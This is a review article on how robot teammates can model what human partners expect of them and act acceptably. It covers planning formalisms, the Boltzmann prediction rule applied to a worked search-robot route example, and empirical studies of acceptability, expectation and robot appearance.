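# Socially acceptable behaviour for robot teammates: how robots model what people expect of them and act on it

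## Background: robot teammates, plans and models

A robot teammate works with one or more people toward a shared goal, and what each of them does depends on what the others do. Robots can work this way when searching damaged buildings, on space missions and in nuclear plants. Their human teammates form beliefs about what the robot can do and what it is for, and judge its conduct against those beliefs. Researchers on socially acceptable robot behaviour study how a robot can estimate these beliefs and account for them when choosing its actions. The field draws on human-robot interaction research and on automated planning, the branch of artificial intelligence that computes sequences of actions for reaching a goal.

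*Plan Explicability and Predictability for Robot Task Planning* (Zhang, Sreedharan and colleagues, 2015) gives the example of a person who wants a robot to darken a room that is too bright. The robot can adjust the blinds, switch off the lights or break the bulbs. If it has trouble moving around the room, breaking the bulbs may be easiest, but a person who doesn't know about that trouble will be baffled. A planner that minimises only the robot's own effort will not favour the light switch.

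### Teammates, tools and moving obstacles

Engineers have tried for more than two decades to define what would make a machine a team member rather than a tool. In *Ten Challenges for Making Automation a Team Player in Joint Human-Agent Activity*, Klein, Woods and colleagues (2004) drew on how people work together to argue that joint activity has four requirements: the participants agree, often tacitly, to work together; they can predict one another; they can direct one another; and they maintain common ground, meaning the knowledge and assumptions they share. Prediction matters because, in closely interdependent work, people can plan their own actions only if they can tell what the others will do. As a warning, they cited the flight management system of commercial jets, which often left pilots wondering what the automation was doing, why, and what it would do next. They also noted that making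 machines more adaptable may make them harder to predict.

In *Beyond Cooperative Robotics*, Johnson, Bradshaw and colleagues (2011) made interdependence central to the design of robot teammates. Designers at the time usually ranked machines on a ten-step scale of autonomy, from a computer that offers no help to one that ignores the human. Johnson and colleagues objected that designers could learn little about teamwork from such a scale. They argued that a machine able to do everything alone but unskilled at working with others would fit badly into most everyday situations, just as a person like that would. They also separated hard interdependence, where one party's action makes another's possible, from soft interdependence, where the help is optional, such as a warning or a message that one is running late. They observed that support for soft interdependence distinguishes great teams from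 good ones.

*AI Challenges in Human-Robot Cognitive Teaming* (Chakraborti, Kambhampati and colleagues, 2017) distinguishes teaming from cohabitation, in which a robot and a person use the same workspace without shared goals or commitments. A delivery cart crossing a hospital corridor has to avoid the people in it, and for them it is a moving obstacle. The same researchers describe a search team in which a robot carries a medical kit and its human partner has found a victim but does not know where to get a kit. The robot has other commitments and cannot deliver the kit, so it leaves it in a hallway where the partner will pass and tells the partner that it is there. To choose this action, the robot needs a common goal and an estimate of what its partner needs and knows, as well as the ability to avoid collisions.

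Current research still does not clearly separate teammates from tools. In *A Taxonomy of Human-Robot Teamwork Requirements*, Mavridou, Taylor and colleagues (2026) collected 361 requirements from standards, technical reports and research papers, and kept only those that support coordinated roles, shared responsibility or distributed decisions toward a common objective. The two researchers who extracted the requirements agreed 87 per cent of the time at first, and one of their main disagreements was over what separates teamwork from ordinary human-robot interaction. In *What Types of Human-AI Teams Exist?*, Hughes and Habli (2026) examined 54 experiments on what researchers called human-AI teams. In the largest group, 18 experiments, an AI system typically made a recommendation and a person decided. Hughes and Habli found this arrangement hard to distinguish from using a tool. If a team had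 to include an AI member that has its own capabilities and that people also perceive as a teammate, 25 of the 54 experiments would not qualify.

Other researchers have set a more practical test of whether the people working with a machine can see what it is doing, predict its next step and direct it. *What Makes a Great Co-Worker in an AI-Native Workplace?* (Choudhuri, Meijer and colleagues, 2026) reports that specialists still dispute whether passing this test makes a machine a teammate. Planning research can proceed without resolving that dispute, as long as the robot and person share a goal, their actions depend on one another, and the person has to anticipate the robot to do their own part.

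### Plans, policies and Markov decision processes

Anticipating a robot means predicting its actions, and automated planning provides precise terms for doing so. A state describes the situation at one moment, usually as a set of facts, such as that the robot is in the lobby and the door is shut. An action changes one state into another. Its preconditions are the facts that must hold before the robot can take it, and its effects are the facts it makes true or false. An action also has a cost, a number that may stand for time, energy or risk.

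A plan is a fixed sequence of actions that leads from the initial state to one in which the goal holds. Its cost is the sum of the costs of its actions, and the optimal plan is the one with the lowest cost that reaches the goal. Chakraborti, Sreedharan and Kambhampati, in *Human-Aware Planning Revisited*, use the word "model" for the actions, initial state and goal together. A robot's model in this sense describes its task, including what the robot can do and the state it starts from.

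With these terms interdependence has a formal definition too. In *Who is Helping Whom?* (2025), it is a pair of actions by two different agents in which the earlier action supplies what the later one needs:

add(a_j) ⊆ pre(a_i)

Here add(a_j) is the set of facts that agent j's action makes true, and pre(a_i) is the set of preconditions of agent i's later action. If a robot unlocks a door and a medic then walks through it, the two actions are interdependent. The formula covers only what Johnson and colleagues called hard interdependence. It excludes a friendly warning, which may help the team a good deal but is not a precondition of any action.

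A fixed plan is suitable when every action has one certain result. When results are uncertain, researchers use a Markov decision process. It consists of states, actions, the probability of each possible next state given the current state and action, and rewards, which are numbers that score each step. "Markov" refers to the assumption that these probabilities depend only on the current state and action, not on earlier ones.

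The solution to a Markov decision process is a policy, which says which action to take in each state. Suppose a robot has to clear rubble and any single attempt may fail. A plan would fix the number of attempts in advance. A policy can tell the robot to go on clearing while rubble remains and to drive on once the way is open. The total reward that a policy collects is its return,

r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …

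where r₀ is the reward at the first step, r₁ the reward at the next, and γ a discount factor between 0 and 1 that makes later rewards count for less. The best policy has the highest return on average. Rewards and costs are two ways of keeping the same account, since a cost of 9 is a reward of −9.

### The robot's model, its model of the person, and the person's model of it

A robot that works alone can plan with its own model (Mᴿ) of what it can do, what it is trying to achieve and what situation it is in. A robot that works around people can use two more models. The robot's model of the person is its estimate of the person's abilities, knowledge and goals. The person's model of the robot is what the person believes Mᴿ to be.

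Sreedharan, Kulkarni and Kambhampati (2024), in *Explainable Human-AI Interaction*, explain that the robot's model of the person helps it anticipate and manage that person's needs and attention. An estimate of the person's model of the robot lets it act in ways the person can interpret, and prepare an explanation when that fails. The example of the medical kit in the hallway depended on the robot's model of the person, while the broken light bulbs show what can happen when the robot lacks an estimate of the person's model of it.

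A person's model of the robot is different from their model of the world, though the two are easy to confuse. For example, a rescuer may know that a corridor has collapsed but believe that the robot has not found out. The rescuer will still predict that the robot will head for the corridor, because the prediction depends on what information they think the robot has.

A robot can also detect a person's mistakes about it more easily than its own mistakes about the person. When a person is wrong about the robot, the robot can locate the error by comparing its own model with its estimate of the person's version, provided the estimate is good. When the robot is wrong about the person, it has nothing to compare its estimate with. Chakraborti and colleagues call the person's real model an "unknown unknown" in that case. The robot can only infer that something is wrong, for instance because an explanation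 that should have satisfied the person did not, and then seek more information. Mᴿ, the robot's best description of the task, can also be wrong, for instance because of a faulty sensor.

Planning research was late to consider the person's model of the robot. Work on human-aware planning, which goes back at least to 2006, relied on the robot's model of the person. The robot inferred what people were doing or intended to do, and planned to help them or keep out of their way. In November 2015, Zhang and colleagues proposed that planning should also consider the robot's model as the person sees it. They warned that this information is hidden, hard to convey and possibly quite unlike the robot's own model. Research on robot motion had already addressed a similar concern, and they extended it to planning whole tasks. In *Balancing Explicability and Explanations*, Chakraborti, Sreedharan and Kambhampati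 (2017) combined the robot's own model, its model of the person and the person's model of the robot in a single problem statement, but they left the robot's model of the person empty, which reduced the person to an observer. In *Interactive Plan Explicability in Human-Robot Teaming*, Zakershahrak and Zhang (2019) again treated the person as an active partner, whose choices and the robot's affect each other. A recent review, *Causal-based approaches to explain and learn from self-extension* (2026), still describes people as having an internal model of the robot, and as falling back on their own view of the task when the robot's behaviour makes no sense to them.

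### A search robot and three routes

Researchers in this field often use search and rescue as a test case because the robot and the person have different information. In *Human-Aware Planning Revisited*, Chakraborti and colleagues place a robot inside a damaged building and a commander outside with a map made before the disaster. Rubble has since blocked some paths, and collapsed walls have opened others. The robot does not report every change because the commander is running the whole operation and could not absorb it all. In Zakershahrak and Zhang's nearly identical setup, a person guides the robot using the old floor plan while the robot's sensors detect obstacles that the plan does not show.

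This invented example follows that pattern. A search robot must reach a certain room. A remote colleague knows which room and follows the robot's track on an old floor plan. The robot can take a corridor, a side passage or a detour. The colleague believes that the corridor costs 5, the side passage 7 and the detour 9. In fact, rubble blocks the corridor, and clearing it brings the cost of that route to 12. The side passage is narrow and costs 11. The detour costs 9, as the colleague believes.

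| Route | Cost the colleague believes | True cost | Distance from the expected track |
|---|---|---|---|
| Corridor | 5 | 12 | 0 |
| Side passage | 7 | 11 | 2 |
| Detour | 9 | 9 | 4 |

The robot's model holds the true costs, assuming its sensors work. The colleague's model of the robot holds the costs from the old floor plan, because the colleague has no reason to think the robot is using anything else. The robot's model of the colleague records that the colleague is using that floor plan, which would let the robot reconstruct the figures 5, 7 and 9.

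The colleague assumes that the robot will take the lowest-cost route, and so expects it in the corridor. The last column of the table gives each route's distance from the expected one, where 0 is a perfect match. In this example, the distance is how much more the route costs than the corridor according to the colleague's floor plan, which is 7 − 5 = 2 for the side passage and 9 − 5 = 4 for the detour. Comparing costs is one accepted way to measure how close a plan is to the expected one. Researchers also measure how similar the plans themselves are, which could give different distances for the same routes.

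Ranked by true cost, the three routes are in the opposite order from the one the colleague believes. A robot that minimises its own cost takes the detour, at 9, which is the route the colleague least expects. To take the route the colleague most expects, it would have to clear the corridor, at a cost of 12. The side passage would cost 11. If the robot turns off toward the detour, the colleague sees only its track leaving the obvious route, and cannot tell whether it has met rubble, lost its bearings or developed a fault.

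## Social acceptability: when a robot teammate's behaviour is acceptable

A robot teammate's behaviour is acceptable if the people it affects would not reasonably object to it from a teammate in that situation. Surprising behaviour can still be acceptable. For example, a remote colleague who sees a search robot take a detour will be surprised, but would probably not object to the route after learning that rubble blocks the corridor.

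An objection is reasonable, in this sense, if the person would still hold it after learning the relevant facts. The colleague would stop worrying that the robot was lost, but might still object that it left the route without warning. The people affected include bystanders as well as the robot's partner. They judge the robot as a teammate, so they expect help and consideration that they would not expect from a passing delivery cart. Their judgement also depends on the situation, so they will make way for a robot rushing a medical kit to a casualty but resent the same behaviour from one carrying laundry.

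### Acceptance, liking, safety and competence

Researchers use "acceptable" in several other ways. Zakershahrak and Zhang call a robot socially acceptable if it is aware of its teammates' expectations and acts accordingly, which makes expected behaviour acceptable by definition. *Towards Shared Embodied Intelligence in Humanoid Robots through Optimization* (2026) applies the word to the design of a humanoid robot called ergoCub. The robot's developers and the polling company Ipsos surveyed 850 people in manufacturing and healthcare about its looks and facial expressions, because comfort and perceived trustworthiness could influence whether people adopt it.

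Whether people adopt a robot is a question of acceptance, and they can adopt or reject it for reasons unrelated to its behaviour. A hospital may keep robots that its staff resent, and a family may leave a considerate robot unused because it is slow. *Conventions and research challenges in considering trust with socially assistive robots* describes a study in which participants followed a robot's instructions partly because they were enthusiastic about being in an experiment.

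How much people like a robot is also a poor guide to whether its behaviour is acceptable. Kumar, Itzhak and colleagues (2026), in *Politeness cannot make up for robots' errors*, cite earlier work in which people found a faulty robot more likeable than a perfect one when the errors were unrelated to the task. In their own experiments, 59 young adults with engineering backgrounds worked with a mobile robot and a robot arm. The polite version of each robot greeted them, offered choices and avoided imposing, while the strict version did none of this. Participants rated a strict robot that worked correctly above a polite one that made mistakes. Competence matters to people, but a competent robot can still behave unacceptably, for instance by finishing its own work quickly in a way that hinders everyone else.

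How a safe robot moves can also affect people's impressions of it. In *Safe, Fluent and Acceptable Motion Generation and Execution for Human–Robot Interaction*, Lopez, Aycard and colleagues (2026) had 111 people interact with a robot arm whose controller always planned to bring it to rest before any collision. The researchers varied whether the arm sped up or slowed down as it avoided the person, and how much distance it kept. Neither change significantly affected participants' reported workload, but participants judged the slowing arm more hesitant, fragile, weak and rough. On a four-point scale from confident to hesitant, it averaged about 2.5, against 2.2 for the arm that sped up. Lopez and colleagues treat these impressions as differences in social acceptability, although someone can find an arm hesitant without objecting to it. People can reasonably object to a robot that endangers them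 for no good reason, so safety is part of acceptability, but it is not the only part.

### Predicting conduct and thinking it right

The word "expect" can express a prediction or a demand, as when a manager tells a new employee "I expect you at nine." In *Norms, Conventions, and the Power of Expectations*, the philosopher Cristina Bicchieri (2014) bases her account of social norms on this difference. An empirical expectation is a belief about what other people will do, such as a nurse's belief that colleagues will keep to the right of a corridor. A normative expectation is a belief about what other people think one ought to do, such as the nurse's belief that colleagues would disapprove of anyone who didn't keep right. According to a review of her book *Norms in the Wild*, Bicchieri understands norms as rules that people prefer to follow on condition that they hold such expectations.

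A robot has no preference for conforming, so only the part of Bicchieri's analysis that concerns the beliefs of the people around it applies. For them, the normative expectation that matters is their own belief about how the robot ought to behave, which Bicchieri would call a personal normative belief. She separates this from beliefs about what a group approves of, because studies regularly find that beliefs about group approval correlate with people's behaviour, but often fail to find this for personal normative beliefs. One person's opinion of how a robot should behave therefore does not establish that a norm exists.

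Bicchieri also argues that people have an ingrained tendency to infer what ought to be from what is. Once a practice becomes habitual, they feel almost entitled to it, although only habit supports the feeling. With robots, this tendency could lead people to condemn harmless behaviour because it is unusual, or to stop objecting to bad behaviour because they have grown used to it.

How far a correct prediction makes conduct right depends on the kind of rule involved. With a convention, such as which side of the road to drive on, everyone gains by doing what the others do, and it hardly matters which side they choose. A robot that keeps to the predicted side therefore does the right thing. Social norms often require people to give up some advantage, so groups support them with praise and blame. They still depend on what others do. Bicchieri gives the example of a person who has not paid their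 dues and offers the reasonable excuse that nobody else pays. That excuse fails for moral norms, such as the one against harming people without reason. Being predictable does not excuse a robot that hurts people. A social norm cannot make conduct acceptable by itself either, since some societies have had norms of honour killing.

### Three test cases

Behaviour that people expect from a robot can still be unacceptable and need correcting. Suppose a robot always cuts in front of people in a corridor. Staff who know its habit predict it perfectly and slow down in time, but they can still reasonably object that they always have to give way and the robot never does. If they stop complaining after a year, that may show only that they have got used to it.

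Suppose a robot suddenly reaches out and catches a falling cup. Nobody predicted the movement, but people would welcome it because they think a teammate who can easily prevent a breakage should do so. Chakraborti and colleagues describe a more serious case, in which a search robot infers that its partner is about to break down a door and moves to catch a board that may fall on the partner. How the robot helps also matters. If its arm had to swing past someone's face to reach the cup, that person could reasonably prefer that the robot let the cup fall.

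In Zhang and colleagues' example, a robot darkens a room by breaking the light bulbs. If the robot explained that it has trouble moving around, the person would no longer be confused but would still object to the broken bulbs, especially as the robot could have asked someone to use the switch. The search robot's detour is different because the colleague has no reason to object to the route after learning about the rubble. The robot rates breaking the bulbs as a good plan only because it doesn't count the owner's loss.

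### What people judge acceptable in shared work

*Designing for Difference* (Livanec, Londoño and colleagues, 2025) provides the most detailed recent evidence on which robot behaviours people judge acceptable in shared work. The researchers filmed a person and a robot unpacking a shopping basket. A human in a full-body suit played the robot, imitating a gripper arm on a mobile base, and the researchers told participants this. The robot put food for the fridge within the person's reach and everything else on its own side of the table, and the person filled the fridge.

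The robot used four unpacking orders. For three of them, the researchers also filmed a version in which the robot put the food in the person's hand. They filmed each of these seven behaviours with a young woman, a young man, a man on crutches and an older woman, making 28 videos. In an online study, 112 people in the United States each rated seven of the videos. The score, out of a maximum of 66, combined ratings of fairness, politeness, usefulness, likeability, perceived intelligence and other qualities.

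| Behaviour | Order of unpacking | Points above the "antisocial" robot |
|---|---|---|
| "Antisocial" | Everything else first, then all the fridge food | 0 |
| Alternating | One fridge item, then one other | 15.1 |
| Fridge food first | All the fridge food, then everything else | 15.8 |
| Two to one | Two fridge items, then one other | 16.7 |

The "antisocial" robot did the same job as the others but left the person waiting with nothing to do. Observers rated it much lower, while the small differences among the other three orders were not statistically significant. They also rated videos with handovers higher on average than those without (54.7 against 48.0), but the lower figure includes the "antisocial" robot, which had no handover version. Judging from the published averages, leaving it out would shrink the gap from nearly 7 points to about 3.

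Before the survey, the researchers predicted how acceptable each combination would be. Of their eight hypotheses about the robot's behaviour, one held fully, three held in part and four failed. They expected observers to object when the robot piled up food in front of the older woman or the man on crutches, but observers did not rate this as significantly less acceptable than alternating. Livanec and colleagues suggest that some differences between the videos were too slight to notice. Although the team came from robotics, psychology and anthropology and had made the videos itself, it could not reliably predict what other people would find acceptable.

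The study measures approval by onlookers, none of whom had to wait for the robot. The questionnaire had no question about whether anyone would object to the robot's behaviour. Even the "antisocial" robot scored about 37 out of 66, by the same calculation from the averages. The ratings show which behaviour people thought was worse, but not the point at which behaviour becomes unacceptable.

### The argument for acting as expected

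Many researchers who plan robot behaviour begin from what people predict, even though prediction and approval can come apart. Their reasoning has four premises and a conclusion:

1. Teammates coordinate by anticipating one another.
2. People anticipate a robot from their beliefs about it.
3. When a robot departs from what people anticipate, it costs them attention, trust and coordination.
4. These costs outweigh what the robot loses on its task by acting as expected.
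5. Therefore the robot should act as expected.

One objection to the first premise is that people also coordinate by talking and by following procedures. Klein and colleagues observed an Army exercise in which a brigade commander could not tell whether one of his staff had noticed an event on a shared display, so he called to check. They also note that bureaucracies with high staff turnover use procedures to make up for a lack of shared experience. Perhaps a robot that announced each step would not need to be easy to anticipate. But announcements take time and attention, and procedures work largely by making people predictable. Chakraborti and colleagues argue that teammates need less explicit communication when they can tell what a robot intends from its behaviour. The premise is most convincing for fast work in which people are too busy to listen.

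People's beliefs may be less definite than the second premise implies. Someone who has never worked with a robot may imagine what they would do in its place. Klein and colleagues observe that this often works between people but usually fails with machines. Imagining this still involves a belief about the robot, that it reasons as they do, so the premise holds. But the resulting expectation may be vague, and two teammates may hold different ones, in which case there is no single expected behaviour.

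In support of the third premise, Zhang and colleagues warn that incomprehensible behaviour can increase people's mental workload and create safety risks. Chakraborti and colleagues add that it can slow decisions and leave trust poorly calibrated. Both papers give these harms as reasons for doing the research but do not measure them. There is also some evidence against the premise. Laurel Riek's *The Social Co-Robotics Problem Space* (2013) reports that people may be willing to overlook a robot's social missteps, and the falling cup example shows that they may even welcome a surprise. A loss of trust is not always bad either, because people who trust a robot too much may misuse it, and a surprise can make them more cautious.

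However, forgiving a robot does not undo the disruption it caused. A person who forgives a robot for stopping suddenly in a doorway has still had to walk around it. The premise is therefore plausible for departures from expected behaviour that people have to interpret or work around, and much less plausible for other departures.

The fourth premise is the weakest because the result of its comparison depends on the task. For the search robot, clearing the corridor has a task cost of 12 and taking the detour has a cost of 9. If the colleague's confusion adds less than 3 to the team's cost, the robot should take the detour. In a simulated search, Zakershahrak and Zhang's planner raised the share of actions that counted as understandable from 67 to 82 per cent, but they did not test whether this would improve the team's performance or reduce the person's mental load, leaving that to later work.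 The ratings that Kumar and colleagues collected also suggest that people may not want a teammate to sacrifice the task for a smoother interaction, although good manners are not the same as expected behaviour. Planning researchers can answer the objection by dropping the general claim. They give the robot a reconciliation weight, a number that sets how much extra task cost it will accept to behave more as expected, and someone must choose that number for each task.

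Even if all four premises were true, they would show only that expected behaviour helps a team work efficiently. The robot that always cuts in front of people could pass that test. Anyone who concludes that a robot should do something because people expect it is sliding from "is" to "ought", as Bicchieri describes. People may also expect something unsafe. Klein and colleagues warn that the more a system adapts to its operators, the more reluctant they may be to adapt to it, because its changes confuse them.

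The argument supports a presumption that a robot should act as expected unless doing so would be objectionable, dangerous or too burdensome, and that it should signal when it is about to do something unexpected. Klein and colleagues give the example of a driver rushing someone to hospital who turns on the emergency blinkers to warn other drivers that the car is less predictable than usual.

### The dispute over the word "teammate"

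Some critics argue that robots cannot be teammates. Their objection matters for acceptability because people judge tools and teammates by different standards. For example, someone who sees a robot arm as a tool may think it is malfunctioning when it suddenly grabs at a falling cup.

Klein and colleagues wanted machines to become "team players", but in 2004 they thought that no existing or foreseeable automation could enter fully into the agreements people make when they work together. These include a commitment to repair misunderstandings and to say when one is dropping out. They thought machines might eventually take part in a limited way, as a young child or a novice does, taking things literally and with little sense of nuance.

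By 2007 sceptics were making a stronger case, arguing that robots lack humanlike mental models and a sense of self, so people may distrust them and reject them from their teams. Researchers working on ways for robots to estimate what a person believes are trying to give them a working substitute for such mental models. This work doesn't give robots a sense of self, but they probably don't need one for tasks such as searching a building with a colleague.

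The computer scientist Ben Shneiderman considers the teammate metaphor inaccurate and harmful, and wants designers to think of powerful tools under human control, according to *From Augmentation to Symbiosis* (2026), a review of research on human-AI collaboration. The review associates talk of teammates with unclear responsibility and with designs that imitate human sociability. Shneiderman's tools are supposed to give predictable results, so he could accept much of the argument that robots should act as people expect while rejecting the label "teammate". His point about responsibility is harder to answer. If calling a robot a teammate leads people to blame it for an accident, they may overlook the designers and managers who could have prevented it.

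Recent evidence on how people treat artificial teammates comes mostly from studies of software. *Working with Agentic 'Teammates'* (2026) notes that earlier studies overwhelmingly used chatbots with a single user, people playing the part of the AI, or video game bots, which makes it difficult to draw conclusions about real workplaces. *Out of sync* (2026) followed students who worked with AI agents for five weeks. Students whose agent was designed to be supportive found it less helpful than other students found an agent designed for cognitive help, but they used more words about teammates and peers when reflecting on the work. The difference in word use was large but imprecise (standardised effect 1.09, 95 per cent confidence interval 0.07 to 2.12), and the researchers caution that word counts do not show that students saw the agent as a teammate. If the pattern holds, people can talk about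 a machine as a teammate without finding it especially useful.

Calling a robot a teammate may also affect how acceptable people find its behaviour. Participants in Livanec and colleagues' study read that social robots "operate as a teammate" before they saw any videos. The researchers did not test whether this introduction raised the ratings, but a further study could do so by showing the same videos to people who have read that the robot is a tool.

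## Expectation: what a person believes about a robot and predicts from it

The remote colleague expects the search robot in the corridor because they believe that the robot is heading for the room, that it can drive there, that the corridor is an efficient route, that the robot prefers efficient routes, and that it is competent to find one. A single false belief can make the prediction wrong.

### The beliefs behind a prediction

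A person's belief about the robot's goal often matters most. Sreedharan, Kulkarni and colleagues (2021), in *A Unifying Bayesian Formulation of Measures of Interpretability in Human-AI Interaction*, describe a floor manager who watches an office robot delivering coffee and thinks it is delivering either coffee or mail. A manager who was sure it was delivering mail would predict the wrong route, even with a perfect understanding of how the robot moves.

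People can also be wrong about a robot's abilities. Boston Dynamics' robot Atlas is shaped like a person but has more degrees of freedom, so it can stand up in ways that no human can. *Acceptable Misalignment* (van Lier, Marinucci and colleagues, 2026) warns that people who judge Atlas by its shape cannot anticipate everything it may do. Someone might stand too close because they expect it to get up the way a person does.

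Two small games in *Teaching Robot Policies to Humans Using Erroneous Examples* (2026) show how missing or mistaken beliefs about effects and values can lead people to predict a robot's behaviour wrongly. In one, a robot crosses a grid to a destination and receives a smaller penalty for each move while riding a skateboard. A person who doesn't know this will expect the robot to go straight there, and will not understand why it turns aside to pick up the skateboard. In the other, a taxi robot delivering a package loses points for driving through mud and gains them for passing recharge stations. A person who thinks the robot values only a short trip will predict that it takes the muddy shortcut.

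Finally, people have beliefs about how well a robot reasons. Leahy and Siu (2024), in *Tell Me What You Want (What You Really, Really Want)*, mention a common type of motion planner that builds a path from random samples and produces jagged movements unless the path is smoothed. A person who knows where the robot's arm is going and what it can do may still wrongly predict a smooth sweep because they assume the robot has worked out the best path.

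Different beliefs can lead to the same wrong prediction, so the prediction alone is not enough to identify the belief behind it. The colleague expects the search robot in the corridor because the old floor plan doesn't show the rubble there. A colleague who knew about the rubble would make the same prediction if they thought the robot could drive over it or would accept the delay.

### From beliefs to probabilities

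Researchers usually turn a person's model of the robot into predictions with an exponential rule, known as Boltzmann or noisy rationality. The person gives every available behaviour some probability, which rises exponentially with the return that the behaviour would earn under their model of the robot. Since a cost is a negative reward, the rule can also be written with costs, as Sreedharan and colleagues do:

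P(τ | M) = exp(−β C(τ)) / Σ exp(−β C(τ′))

Here τ is a behaviour, such as a route, M is the person's model of the robot, and C(τ) is the cost of that behaviour according to M. The sum runs over all available behaviours, so the probabilities add up to 1. The parameter β ≥ 0 sets how strongly the person expects the robot to choose the behaviour with the lowest cost.

The colleague believes the routes have costs of 5, 7 and 9. With β = 1, the exponentials are e⁻⁵ = 0.00674, e⁻⁷ = 0.00091 and e⁻⁹ = 0.00012, which add up to 0.00777. Dividing each by this total gives the probabilities in the fifth column below.

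| Route | Believed cost | β = 0 | β = 0.5 | β = 1 | β = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Corridor | 5 | 33.3% | 66.5% | 86.7% | 98.2% |
| Side passage | 7 | 33.3% | 24.5% | 11.7% | 1.8% |
| Detour | 9 | 33.3% | 9.0% | 1.6% | 0.03% |

With β = 1, the colleague gives the detour a probability of 1.6 per cent, although it is the robot's best route. If the colleague knew the true costs of 12, 11 and 9, the same rule would give the corridor 4.2 per cent, the side passage 11.4 and the detour 84.4. The predictions differ only because the colleague's beliefs about the costs differ.

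At β = 0 the person has no idea what the robot will do. As β grows, the rule approaches the simpler assumption that the person expects only the optimal route. Sreedharan and colleagues use β to cover both how well the person thinks the robot plans and how well the person can tell apart routes that are almost equally good, so the formula cannot separate the two. A colleague who gives the side passage a 24.5 per cent chance may doubt the robot's planning, or may be unable to see from the floor plan which route is shorter.

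The value of β also depends on the unit of cost, because doubling every cost has the same effect as doubling β. *Probabilistic Plan Legibility with Off-the-shelf Planners* (Persiani and Hellström, 2026) avoids this by dividing the lowest cost of reaching a goal by the lowest cost of reaching it with a plan that includes the actions observed so far, and using that ratio in the exponential.

People may have more than one model of a robot. Their prediction is then an average of what each model predicts, weighted by how much they believe it. Suppose the colleague thinks it 70 per cent likely that the old floor plan is right and 30 per cent likely that the true costs apply. With β = 1, the probability the colleague gives the detour rises from 1.6 to 26.4 per cent, but the corridor is still the most likely route at 61.9 per cent.

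Sreedharan et al. add the possibility that the robot is following a model the person has not thought of. They represent this as a model under which every behaviour is equally likely. Suppose the colleague starts out 95 per cent sure of the old floor plan and leaves 5 per cent for the unknown model. When the robot takes the detour, the unknown model's share jumps to 52 per cent, because the detour had a one in three chance under that model and only a 1.6 per cent chance under the old floor plan. After one turn, the colleague thinks it more likely than not that they don't understand the robot.

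### How rational people expect a robot to be

The exponential rule assumes approximate rationality, meaning that better options are more likely and departures from the best one are random. According to *Explicability?* (2018), almost all earlier related work had made the stronger assumption that the human observer is perfectly rational.

Researchers also use the rule to predict what people themselves will do, and most of the evidence against it comes from that use. Laidlaw and Dragan (2022), in *The Boltzmann Policy Distribution*, describe a commuter who can walk to work by route A, B or C. Route B is the shortest, but the commuter takes route A four days running. The rule still predicts B with high confidence on the fifth day, because it treats each departure from the best route as an independent error. People are consistent, whether from habit, bias or limited attention. Laidlaw and Dragan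 found that in some environments the rule predicted people's behaviour no better than chance. They did better by applying the exponential to whole policies, so that each action a person took changed the prediction of the next. This version still assumes that people are usually close to optimal, which held well enough in the cooking game they tested it in.

People can also be short-sighted. In *Robot Planning with Mathematical Models of Human State and Action* (Dragan, 2017), a person takes a mug from a robot in the most comfortable way, then has to change grip to put it on a shelf. Simulations in *Human irrationality* (2021) showed that a robot can badly misjudge what someone wants if it mistakes short-sightedness for random error. Adjusting β helps, but *The Effect of Modeling Human Rationality Level on Learning Rewards* (2022) reports that it cannot always make up for a systematic bias.

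These studies are about how people act, and people may expect a robot to be more rational than they are. Leahy and Siu's survey of psychological research partly supports this. It lists the belief that agents move efficiently toward their goals as a common expectation people have of one another, with no known exceptions. The exponential rule is therefore a reasonable model of what a person first expects from an unfamiliar robot, but it probably becomes less accurate as the person learns the robot's habits. A colleague who has watched the robot take the detour four times will expect it to do so again, even if the floor plan still shows a shorter route.

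The rule's results also depend on how the routes are counted. If the floor plan showed a second corridor that also cost 5, each corridor would get 46.4 per cent, down from 86.7 for the single corridor. Sreedharan and colleagues argue that this is right, because a person should be more surprised when a robot passes up many good options than when it passes up one. Their argument is convincing if the corridors are separate, but if the two "routes" are the left and right sides of one corridor, the figure falls only because that corridor was listed twice.

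### Theory of mind, first and second order

Theory of mind is the ability to explain and predict others' behaviour by attributing mental states to them, such as beliefs and goals. Persiani and Hellström distinguish its levels by how many of these attributions are nested. An observer who attributes a goal to a robot uses first-order theory of mind, and a robot that estimates which goal the observer attributes to it uses second-order theory of mind. In the search example, the colleague's belief that the robot will take the corridor is first-order, and the robot's estimate of that belief is second-order.

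The nesting could continue, but researchers usually stop there. Sreedharan and colleagues assume that the person does not expect the robot to take the person's beliefs into account. This assumption keeps the calculation manageable, but it can be wrong. If the colleague thinks the robot knows about the old floor plan, they may expect a message whenever the robot leaves the obvious route, and take its silence to mean all is well.

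A robot cannot observe what a person believes about it. In *Building Second-Order Mental Models for Human-Robot Interaction*, Brooks and Szafir (2019) imagine people walking past a robot arm that is packing a box. Someone confident that the arm will stay near the box passes close by, while someone who thinks it may swing elsewhere keeps well away. They have the same goal and differ only in their beliefs about the arm. The robot could ask people what they believe, but Brooks and Szafir consider this intrusive and possibly inefficient. Researchers have therefore looked for ways to estimate these beliefs from people's judgements and actions.

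Asking people what they expect of a robot may not work, because they find their expectations hard to put into words. Leahy and Siu recommend watching experts at work as well as interviewing them, because as people become expert at a task, they carry out its basic steps automatically and leave them out when they describe it.

People's models of the same machine can also differ widely. Popowski et al. (2026), in *People Can Accurately Predict Behavior of Complex Algorithms*, compared what people thought an algorithm was doing with what its designers intended. Participants whose account fully matched the design predicted the algorithm's behaviour correctly 97.5 per cent of the time, so they had little trouble applying a correct model. Arriving at one was harder, and in all but one condition most participants used some other model, though many of them still predicted well. A robot therefore cannot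 infer that someone understands it from their correct predictions.

### Where expectations come from

People form expectations of a robot before it has done anything, partly from its appearance. In *The Influence of Human-like Appearance on Expected Robot Explanations*, Kopecka and Such (2025) showed each of 180 people in the UK a picture of one of three household robots. On a scale of human likeness from 0 to 100, Toyota's Human Support Robot scores about 10, the humanoid Nao 46 and the lifelike Nadine 97. Each participant read descriptions of ten chores the robot had done, chosen at random from 26, and wrote how they would expect the robot to explain each one. Kopecka and Such then sorted the 1,800 answers by whether they implied human mental capacities, such as wanting, knowing or seeing.

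Most of the answers did so for every robot: 64 per cent for the Toyota robot, 72 for Nao and 74 for Nadine. The correlation with human likeness was statistically significant but weak (ρ = 0.176, p = 0.018), and Kopecka and Such did not correct for the number of tests they ran. Each level of human likeness was represented by only one robot, so some other difference between the three could have produced the trend. The high figure for even the least human-like robot is more striking than the trend. Kopecka and Such suggest that it may come from their introduction, which described each robot as autonomous. They also suggest that people attribute a mind to a robot without noticing, even if they would hesitate to do so when asked directly. The study measured the explanations that people expected, so it does not show whether human likeness makes their predictions of a robot's behaviour worse.

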